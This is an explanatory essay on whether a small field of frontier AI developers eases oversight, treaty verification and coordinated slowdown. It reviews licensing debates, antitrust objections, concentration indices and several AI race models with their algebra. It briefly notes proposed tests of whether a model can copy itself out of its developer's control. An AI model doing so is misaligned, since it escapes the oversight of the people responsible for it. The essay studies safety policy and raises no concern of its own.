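# Would fewer frontier AI developers make oversight, verification and restraint easier?

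## What is claimed when people say fewer developers would be safer?

Under proposed licensing rules for frontier AI, no one could train or release AI models above some threshold without a government's permission. The rules would apply to frontier developers, which are organisations such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models at or near the most capable level of the day. Critics object that licensing shuts out newcomers and entrenches the companies that already lead. Some defenders accept that it would keep the field small but see this as an advantage, because they think a few developers are easier to inspect, to bind by international agreement and to coordinate toward caution.

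On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked a US Senate subcommittee to set up a regulator that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. According to the transcript (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*), he also wanted independent audits and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control. Gary Marcus, a professor and AI researcher, favoured licensing modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, in which a developer would have to persuade outside reviewers that the benefits outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded under questioning that some tools might need a licence. When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any scheme could cover such a large field,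 Altman answered that he was thinking of later, much more powerful systems.

Altman treated the small number of developers as a fact that made regulation practical. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus heavily on the few companies able to train such models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. None of his three requests was a cap on the number of developers. The stronger view, that governments should welcome a small field or even bring one about, goes beyond what he asked for.

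### The objection

By September 2026 the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown, and smaller firms were complaining more sharply that such measures would favour the largest developers. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report, includes several versions of this objection. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, argued that whichever company had the strongest model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that when incumbents lock up a market, their rivals must either sell themselves to the incumbents or close. The AI company Perplexity advised scepticism whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position.

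Bellamy and Bedoya's complaint was about a freeze, which preserves the existing gap between leaders and followers. A licence lets its holders carry on, but the cost of qualifying weighs more on small firms than on large ones. Leaders gain in both cases, so the complaint also applies to licensing, but how much they gain from a licence depends on what it costs to get one and who has to apply.

Other critics question the companies' motives. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, accepted that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held". But he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while their advantage is threatened by cheaper open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Washington Examiner's opinion article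 *Anthropic Armageddon* went further and warned of regulatory capture, in which a dominant company shapes the rules to protect incumbents instead of the public. These concerns are a good reason to check the companies' arguments against evidence from people with less to gain, but the arguments could still be right, since a rule can both profit a company and lower risk.

The objection and the reply both depend on licensing keeping the field small. If newcomers can train comparable models anyway, licensing won't entrench anyone or provide whatever safety a small field brings.

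### Four separate claims

The idea that a small field is safer combines four claims, and each could be true while the others are false:

- Developers with fewer rivals cut fewer corners on safety.
- Inspectors can see more when there are fewer sites to inspect.
- Governments can bind fewer parties by treaty more easily than many.
- A few companies can agree to slow down more easily than a crowd.

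The claim about cutting corners concerns restraint, meaning developing AI more slowly or more carefully than one could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote of a commercially driven "race to the bottom" that can make AI's risks more acute. The best-known formal version is a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams can reach a goal sooner by taking fewer safety precautions.

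Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory. Suppose two developers can each work carefully or fast. If both are careful, each gains 3. If both hurry, each gains 1. If only one hurries, it gains 4 and the careful one gets nothing. Each developer therefore gains more by hurrying, whatever the other does. The only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, is for both to hurry, although both would prefer to be careful together. Since this problem can arise with just two developers, reducing a field from ten to three doesn't remove it by itself, and anyone who thinks that smaller numbers help has to show how they change what each developer stands to gain.

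Amodei also gives an argument on the other side. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because recruits, customers and journalists reward them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join, and that those rivals then become much more interested in it. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism he describes requires rivals. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments and businesses tend to be more risk-averse than consumers. Competition for these customers could therefore reward care.

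The claim about inspection concerns oversight, meaning outsiders' ability to see what a developer does and to correct it. Amodei proposes that every frontier developer take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access, who would check safety practices and report incidents. His precedent is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Each extra developer would need another team of assessors, so a small field would save scarce staff. But oversight also requires the power to correct a developer, and Gertz and Kilcrease warn that the government may lose some of its power to protect national security if any one AI provider becomes "too big to fail". Inspectors might then find every fault in a dominant company and have no credible way to make it stop. A small field also doesn't supply an inspector where the law hasn't appointed one. The Cato Institute,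 a libertarian think tank, complains in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that no one knows which US agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what counts as breaking them.

Treaties require verification, which means checking that a party to a rule or an agreement is keeping it. The parties to a treaty are states. Senator Lindsey Graham told Altman in 2023 that the United States would never quite get this right without doing something about China, and Altman answered that a world organisation might not be necessary but that some set of controls had to have global effect. Three years later, Americans are still divided over this problem. Amodei, whom WKAR quoted, wants any agreement with China to have "ironclad verifiability" or to be limited enough that cheating would not be an existential military threat. Susan Rice, a former US national security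 adviser, called for a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models. President Trump dismissed the fears behind a slowdown and wrote that only China is happy about it. A merger between two American companies would not change the number of states that have to agree, but it could help a treaty indirectly by leaving each government responsible for fewer sites.

The claim about an agreement among companies has the most recent support. Gertz and Kilcrease write that a more decentralised market may make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety practice. They add that they aren't making a causal argument for one market structure over another, so this is a hypothesis. Even someone who fears a single dominant AI project can accept that decentralised development may well make it harder to maintain high safety standards in common. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination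 to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that frontier companies could avoid a race to the bottom by working together, but that they fear scrutiny under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A Lawfare article on the same problem cites a leading company's statement that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

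In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies instead signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should it become necessary (Fortune, 2026). A law that binds every developer would not depend on a handful of companies trusting each other, and could in principle work with five developers or with fifty, provided that someone can enforce it.

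Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, told NPR that a "privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy", because it would lock in the few companies that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging an illegal deal to slow development that would delay improvements to the subscriptions the consumers pay for. These critics see easy agreement among a few companies as the harm that competition law exists to prevent.

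### How a field becomes small

The safety benefits of having fewer developers depend on how the field shrinks. A licence threshold keeps out developers who can't qualify, and gives the authority a list of who is training what and a sanction it can impose. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 come close to this without requiring permission in advance. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would undergo mandatory tests and audits, and authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use under clear procedures.

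The US government has already blocked models without any such procedure. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, recount that in June 2026 Anthropic had to cut off access to its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would require safety tests and also encourage competition, so on their view a government can have strict oversight without wanting fewer developers. They think rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary but leave out the markets for data, cloud computing and search that those companies depend on.

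Mergers reduce the number of rivals but give outsiders no new right to inspect the merged company. A joint public project, usually compared to the wartime Manhattan Project, could leave a single developer. That would end racing within the country, but the government would be inspecting its own work, and a rival state might respond with its own project. High costs can also reduce the number of developers without any policy, because training a frontier model requires a huge upfront expense while each further use costs little, which favours large producers. The remaining developers take on no new duties. Licensing gives the government powers over developers that mergers and high costs don't, so its benefits can't be assumed for either of them.

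### Who is at the frontier, and how many

In late 2026, the American frontier developers usually listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. The consumers' antitrust suit names all of them except Meta. A separate suit, which seeks to stop AI development, names all five, according to a headline in a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control"). Microsoft, which Altman counted in 2023, is a defendant in neither suit, though its chief executive has joined the calls for a slower pace. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the best-known developers in China. Elsewhere, Cohere in Canada and the Institute of Foundation Models train their own models, which are some way behind the leaders'.

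The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on AI supply chains, put numbers on this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. The index is the sum of the squares of every participant's share, multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ sᵢ²

A single participant with the whole market scores 10,000 on the index, and four equal ones score 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal-sized participants. The table gives Akimitsu's figures with this conversion added.

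| What is counted | Period | Index | Equal-sized participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of frontier models | 2025 | about 490 | about 20 |
| Providers, by use of their models on one platform | 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | about 9 |
| Countries of frontier developers | 2023 | about 2,977 | about 3.4 |
| Countries of frontier developers | 2026, to July | about 5,539 | about 1.8 |

The field is not concentrated by company, but two countries produce most of the models. Of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample from the research group Epoch AI, Chinese organisations released 79 (48 percent) and American ones 68 (41 percent). The shares for 2025, the last full year, give a concentration index of roughly 4,000, equivalent to about two and a half equal-sized countries. The figure of 1.8 countries rests on only 23 models, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. The platform figure covers only OpenRouter,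 a service that routes requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out models that people use directly.

A sample with 164 models in a single year also defines the frontier broadly. It counts each release equally, so a developer that publishes many modest models weighs more than one that publishes a single very strong one. The figures of twenty equal-sized developers and five American leaders measure different things. Counting training runs gives another total, since one company can have several under way, and a merger may not change the number of runs. An inspector who must assess each new model, as Amodei's proposals would require, can estimate the workload better by counting runs than by counting companies.

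How many developers a law covers will depend on where it sets its threshold. Gertz and Kilcrease distinguish frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time, from powerful AI, meaning any system above a certain level of capability. A rule for models at or near the frontier moves with the leaders, so it can keep covering a handful of companies as long as only a handful lead. Altman's licence for efforts above a certain scale of capabilities would have a fixed threshold, and each follower that reached it would need a licence. Both thresholds will matter a good deal if the followers are close behind, and Bellamy estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

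Some provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Another article in Lawfare describes this threshold as a way to spare smaller developers, but adds that startups deny it frees them from the burden. The threshold is also weak as a safety measure because it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. In *Part 2*, Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, whereas Altman spoke in 2023 of a few companies. If a regulator defined the frontier as the defendants in the antitrust suit, it would have four American companies to oversee. If it used Akimitsu's sample, it would have the equivalent of about twenty, and nearly half of the models would come from China.

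## How does the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model make extra teams dangerous?

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical form to the claim that developers with fewer rivals cut fewer corners. It calculates how careful each team in a race to build AI would be. The paper was a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford. The version published in the journal *AI and Society* under the same title (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) offers the results as a guide to safer development only if they "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

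The model contains only teams, with no companies, governments or laws. The danger of extra teams follows from a few assumptions about them, and the algebra is short enough to check by hand.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (the Greek letter mu), with every value in that range equally likely.
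- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

Precautions therefore lower a team's score, point for point. A team that wins and avoids disaster gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, including those that were careful. If a rival wins safely, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

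The value of µ determines how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. At µ = 1, a team with no ability that takes no precautions can match the ablest possible team that takes every precaution. At µ = 6, the weak team would be five points behind.

Each team picks the safety level that gives it the highest average payoff, given what the others do, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. How far they cut depends on n, e, µ and what the teams know about one another.

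### When no team knows any capability

Suppose teams don't know even their own capability. They all face the same problem, so they all choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

A team that lowers its safety level by ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. The extra score changes the outcome only if the team's capability is less than ε below that of its most capable rival, and the chance of that is ε/µ however many rivals there are. Winning is worth s on average, and an equally careful rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so each extra win adds se. The gain from winning more often is therefore εse/µ.

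The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ/(en) is above 1, teams take complete precautions. The chance of a disaster is:

1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and 0 otherwise

With e = 1, µ = 1 and two teams, each team chooses s = 0.5. Cutting safety by another 0.01 would raise a team's expected payoff by 0.005 by improving its chance of winning, and lower it by 0.005 by making disaster more likely if it wins. With five teams at the same safety level, the gain would still be 0.005, but the loss would be only 0.002, because each team wins one time in five and the risk it adds matters only if it wins. Each team therefore keeps cutting until s = 0.2.

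### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own capability x can choose its level of safety based on x. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, so the most capable team always wins. A team with capability x is the most capable with probability (x/µ)^(n−1).

If the team lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals that are slightly abler than itself. The number of such rivals depends on how quickly safety rises with capability, written s′(x). Its chance of winning goes up by:

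ε(n − 1)x^(n−2) / [µ^(n−1)(1 − s′(x))]

As before, each extra win is worth se, and the cost is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost and cancelling gives:

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

A straight line solves this equation:

s(x) = x/T, where T = 1 + e(n − 1)

In the model, a team takes complete precautions only if its capability reaches a threshold, T. A team below T cuts its precautions in proportion to how far it falls short. Adding rivals raises T, so a team of any given capability below T becomes less careful.

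The overall chance of a disaster is the average of 1 − s(x) over the likely capabilities of the winner:

1 − nµ/[(n + 1)T] if µ is less than T, and (T/µ)^n/(n + 1) otherwise

### When every team knows every capability

When all capabilities are public, only the two most capable teams, the leader and the runner-up, matter. Δ is the difference between their capabilities. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

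Suppose the leader has capability 1.0 and the runner-up 0.8, with e = 0.5. If the leader chooses s = 0.5, its score is 0.5, which the runner-up can match with s = 0.3. Going just below 0.3 would let the runner-up win and get about 0.3, while losing would give it half of 0.5, or 0.25, so it would overtake. If the leader chooses s = 0.4 instead, the runner-up has to go down to 0.2 to win, and losing also gives it 0.2. The runner-up then gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can stay at 0.4 and win.

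In general, overtaking gives the runner-up s − Δ and losing gives it (1 − e)s. These are equal when the leader's safety level is:

s = Δ/e

The leader takes complete precautions if its lead Δ is at least e. If the lead is smaller, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. In this example the chance is 60 percent, even though the leader is certain to win.

The number of teams enters through the lead. With n capabilities scattered evenly between 0 and µ, the expected lead is µ/(n + 1). More teams crowd the range, and the runner-up tends to be closer. Averaging over all possible leads gives the chance of a disaster:

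1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is less than e

If µ is larger than e, some leads are larger than the leader needs for complete safety, and the formula gains a term:

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n]

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) build on the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and give the same formula. They also attribute the danger of a larger field to the shrinking gap between the top two teams.

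### What the formulas give

The table shows the chance of a disaster with two, five and ten teams. In the rows with e = 1 and µ = 1, the teams are bitter rivals and cutting corners can make up for any lack of ability. In the rows with e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the rivalry is milder and the race depends mostly on ability.

| Enmity and µ | Capabilities that teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
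| e = 1, µ = 1 | None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | Their own | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| e = 1, µ = 1 | Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 6 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 6 | Their own | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| e = 0.5, µ = 6 | Everyone's | 0.081 | 0.187 | 0.328 |

These figures show how much the model's answer depends on µ and e. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured either value for real developers.

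Among bitter rivals, every extra team adds danger, but each adds less than the one before. Halving the field from ten to five lowers the risk of disaster only from 0.91 to 0.83, and a race between two teams still ends in disaster two times in three. The formulas hold only for two or more teams, but a lone team has nobody to overtake and gains nothing by cutting corners, so it chooses complete safety and the risk falls to zero. On these assumptions, a policy that left three or four licensed developers would keep most of the danger of a crowded field, and only a monopoly would remove it.

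In a race that depends on ability, the number of teams may not matter. Armstrong and colleagues write that extra teams always increase the danger when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but their formula for that case gives a risk of zero whenever µ is at least en. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is zero with up to twelve teams and about 0.08 with thirteen.

### When extra teams make the race safer

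Extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, five teams are about four times safer than two. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Adding teams has two opposite effects on the risk. With two teams, T is 1.5, so any team with a capability above 1.5 takes complete precautions. With five teams, T rises to 3, and many more teams take incomplete precautions. But a disaster can happen only if the winner is one of those teams, and the winner is the most capable team. The best of two teams falls below 1.5 with probability (1.5/6)², or 1 in 16. The best of five falls below 3 with probability (3/6)⁵, or 1 in 32. When the winner does fall below the threshold, the average risk of disaster is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and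 a sixth for five. The overall probability of disaster is therefore 1/48 with two teams and 1/192 with five.

At µ = 3, the risk is higher with five teams (0.17) than with two (0.08). The better of two teams falls below its threshold of 1.5, and so takes some risk with safety, one time in four, while all five teams in the larger field are below their threshold of 3 and take some risk. The two fields are equally risky near µ = 3.8, and above that point five teams are safer. Stronger enmity raises the point, to about µ = 7.3 when e = 1, so this happens only if ability counts for a great deal or rivals are fairly friendly.

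Even in this exception, adding teams reduces the risk only up to a point. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk falls as the field grows from two teams to five, then rises, and nine teams are about as dangerous as two. Cutting that field from ten teams to five would make the race safer, but cutting it further to two would undo nearly half of the benefit.

Armstrong and colleagues don't take this as a reason to break up teams. They think dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and that the divided teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities. If a real company split, people who know the old team's work would end up on both sides. That would bring the race closer to the case where capabilities are public, in which more teams always means more danger.

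### Mergers and enmity

To reduce the number of teams, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a policy to "encourage groups to merge". They also list joint projects among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A merger could therefore help in two ways in their model, by removing a competitor and by giving former rivals a shared interest in the result.

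In the formulas, a merger amounts to removing one team and redrawing everyone's capability. Real mergers combine particular teams, and the effect on risk depends on which ones. For example, with five teams, public capabilities, e = 1 and µ = 1, the average risk before any merger is 0.83. Assume that a merged team keeps the capability of its better half. If the leader merges with the runner-up, the next rival is further behind and the risk falls to 0.67. Any other merger leaves the gap between the top two teams unchanged, so the risk stays at 0.83. If the merging pair is chosen at random, the average is 0.82, whereas the formula for four teams gives 0.80.

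Mergers can also do harm if the combined team is more capable than its parts, a possibility that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. Suppose the three ablest teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6. The leader is 0.3 ahead and the risk is 0.7. If the two followers merge and reach 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 0.9. So in the public case, having fewer teams helps only if it leaves the leader further ahead. Under the model, a government that encouraged trailing companies to merge so that they could keep up with the leader would make the race more dangerous, despite reducing the number of developers.

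Reducing enmity can lower risk as much as removing teams. When no team knows any capability, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear in the formula only as a product, so halving either has the same effect. The result is similar when capabilities are public. With µ = 1 and five teams, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 0.83 to 0.67, and so does cutting the number of teams to two while e stays at 1.

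Bova and colleagues used this model to study a windfall clause, a pledge by AI companies to give away a large share of any extreme profits from transformative AI. The pledge narrows the difference between winning and losing, so it has the same effect in the equations as lower enmity. In their standard example, with two firms, µ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 23 percent when capabilities are public. If both firms pledge half the windfall to causes, and regard the money going there as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity drops to about 0.31 and the risk to about 15 percent. If they pledge everything, the risk is zero.

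Bova and colleagues found that firms in this example would be better off signing even the full pledge, as long as they considered the donations at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs. Firms in a larger field have more to gain from signing, because the race they would avoid is more dangerous. The calculation leaves out how hard it would be to get many firms to sign and to make a winner with enormous power keep its word. Still, it shows that rivals can escape a dangerous equilibrium without reducing the number of firms in the market.

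### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team without this information can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to take risks or close enough to a rival to overtake it.

The case in which teams don't know their own capability was more plausible in 2013, when Armstrong and colleagues argued that research groups knew their resources but had no idea how hard AI would be to build or which route would work. Today's developers sell successive models, and their rivals can buy access and test them. A regulator can't make developers forget what they have learned, so it can only choose between races in which teams know only their own capability and races in which they know everyone's.

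Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity (e) and on how much capability matters (µ). With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 0.78 if teams know only their own capability (private information) and 0.67 if they know everyone's (public information). Above about µ = 1.7, private information is safer, and at µ = 6 public information is nearly four times as dangerous, as the table shows. At e = 1, private information is never more dangerous than public information.

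Under private information, a disaster requires every team to be weak, because the best team wins, so its probability falls in proportion to 1/µ^n as µ grows. Under public information, a disaster only requires the runner-up to be close to the leader, however strong both are, so its probability falls only in proportion to 1/µ. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when enmity is low and ability counts for little, and keep their knowledge secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can destroy the trust that agreements need.

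This finding conflicts with calls for transparency, which are a large part of the case for oversight, but only where transparency would let rivals learn about each other's capabilities. Embedded evaluators who reported only to a regulator would tell rivals nothing, so they wouldn't affect the equilibrium. A rule that made developers publish their latest test scores could affect it. The model doesn't cover a rule that made them publish their safety practices, because its teams choose their precautions at the same moment and never react to what the others have done.

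### When luck decides part of the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, tested the information result by dropping the assumption that the highest score always wins. They model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability:

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

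The number m measures decisiveness, or how reliably a better score brings victory. At m = 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever its score. At m = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time, and one that is 0.5 ahead wins about 95 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the higher score is certain to win, and the model reduces to that of Armstrong and colleagues.

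Luck makes both states more careful, since cutting corners gives a less certain advantage. It also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In the paper's main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, knowing each other's capabilities makes the race safer, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to gamble. At every level of luck, the race is at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities as it is under private information.

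The warning about transparency therefore applies mainly to races in which a small advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small advantage to be highly decisive when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and less decisive when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. If frontier models improve mainly because developers scale up known methods, the AI race is closer to the type in which openness between rivals is dangerous, but openness should help if progress still depends on unpredictable discoveries.

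The historical cases in "Racing to the Precipice" suggest that knowing a rival's position can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40, so accurate information might have prevented some of the buildup. But the launch of Sputnik showed Americans that the Soviet Union was a close rival in space, which pushed them to speed up. These examples were chosen to illustrate the model, and the missile buildup is more an example of an arms race than of engineers skipping safety work. The cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but not how common they are.

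Emery-Xu and colleagues model only two states, so they can't test directly whether adding competitors raises the risk. But luck changes the effect of an extra team. Under the original rules with public capabilities, a newcomer far behind the top two is harmless because it never wins and the leader ignores it. If a laggard can win by luck, such a newcomer has some chance of building the AI, and laggards tend to take fewer precautions. But luck also tends to make everyone more careful, so the net effect in a crowded field isn't obvious.

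### Other assumptions that matter

In the original model, every team has the same odds because all capabilities are drawn from one range, and every team feels the same enmity toward every other. Actual fields have a few leaders and many teams far behind them. When capabilities are public and the best score wins for certain, a licence that excluded only the teams far behind would change nothing, because the leader's precautions depend only on the runner-up. Enmity also differs from pair to pair. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. One hostile rival may matter more than several friendly ones, and a simple count of teams would not reflect that.

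A larger lead doesn't always make a race safer. It does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because the leader can be more careful without being overtaken. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a strategic model of competing states, suggests that the effect depends on how hostile the states are. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If that holds for AI, consolidation that leaves one developer far ahead of a bitter rival could make the race more dangerous.

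Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster, so losing teams do no damage however reckless they are. Real developers test and release dangerous systems whether or not they finish first, and Emery-Xu and colleagues account for this by letting the loser's safety level affect the risk too. Each state then bears less of the harm from its own carelessness and relies more on the other's caution, so both take fewer precautions. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to the risk, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, the safety level is half what it would be if only the winner's mattered. This strengthens the case for having few developers, because each additional one could cause a disaster even if it has no chance of winning.

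The model simplifies AI development into a race with a single finish line. AI companies sell many generations of systems along the way, and a company that released an unsafe one could lose customers long before anyone reached the goal. If safety features help to sell a product, each unit of safety lowers a company's score by less than the full point the model assumes, and competition pushes less strongly toward recklessness. A team in the model also chooses its safety level once and keeps it to the end, whereas the leaders of a real company might slow down sharply if they came to believe that their next system could be catastrophic. But they might also misjudge the danger or trust a safety plan that doesn't work, while teams in the model know their exact chance of causing a disaster and can choose complete safety.

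The model has no regulator. If a regulator could make every team keep its safety level at 0.95 or above, the winner would have to comply too, so the chance of a disaster couldn't exceed 5 percent, whether there were two teams or fifty. A safety duty that binds every developer at once would work the same way, making the number of teams nearly irrelevant to the risk. But it would be hard to enforce, because a safety level of 0.95 is a probability that no inspector can read from a company's records. If inspectors can enforce the rule only on a few developers, the number of teams matters again, but because of staffing and access, which the equations don't cover.

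Finally, the teams in the model interact only once, so they can't slow down on condition that a rival does the same or punish one that breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, call the model static for this reason. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents one of the newer models in which tied firms may pause together. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium when a race is especially dangerous, but they don't model how teams would reach or keep them. Their model therefore leaves out any safety benefit of a small field that comes from developers being able to watch one another and respond.

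## Do newer models agree that more competitors mean more risk?

The patent-race models of the 1970s and 1980s relate the number of firms to how hard and how fast they do research, but as Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, research in those models can't cause a disaster that hits every firm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman added the disaster, but each of their teams decides only once, and only the winner's decision counts. In newer models, developers divide computing power between uses, are harmed by one another's accidents, or watch and respond to one another. Risk usually rises with the number of developers in these models, but in one of them it falls once there are more than two. The reasons for this difference matter for licensing.

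### Why two rivals can be worse than ten

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models N developers of the same risky technology. Each chooses how tightly to restrict its own version. Looser restrictions make a version stronger, but if any version is looser than some threshold, which nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest version. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize. A developer of strength x wins with probability xᵐ divided by the sum of every developer's xᵐ, where m measures how decisive a small advantage is.

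In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of restriction. Being stricter than the loosest rival lowers a developer's chance of winning without lowering the risk, so each developer loosens its restrictions to match. The developer that values winning most sets the level, because it gains most from loosening a little further. Excluding that developer could make the whole field more careful, while excluding one that values winning less would only reduce the number of rivals.

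To see the effect of the number, let w be the value of the prize to the keenest developer, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1. Developers can hold to a given level only if the temptation to loosen a little more is no greater than the risk it adds. Rearranging Polborn's condition gives the temptation as:

m(N − 1)w / [N(N + w)]

With m = 1 and w = 0.5, the temptation is 0.100 for two developers, 0.095 for three, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten. A developer with many rivals probably won't win, and a slightly stronger product barely improves its chances, but a catastrophe would harm it just as much as if it had few rivals. Going from one developer to two creates the danger, and each further developer reduces it a little. Under these assumptions, a licensing requirement that cut the field from ten developers to three would make the remaining developers more reckless.

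This result depends on the size of the prize. If w is above 1, meaning winning matters more than avoiding the catastrophe, three developers are more reckless than two. The temptation peaks at three developers when w = 3 and at four when w = 8. If m is large enough, every developer drops all its restrictions, however small the prize. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because one careful developer can't lower the risk when the others are reckless.

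Polborn also assumes that an extra developer adds no danger of its own, since every version is subject to the same unknown limit. This assumption fits a danger that lies in the technology itself. His example is the worry among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. The assumption fits less well if developers can cause separate accidents, for example by losing control of their own models.

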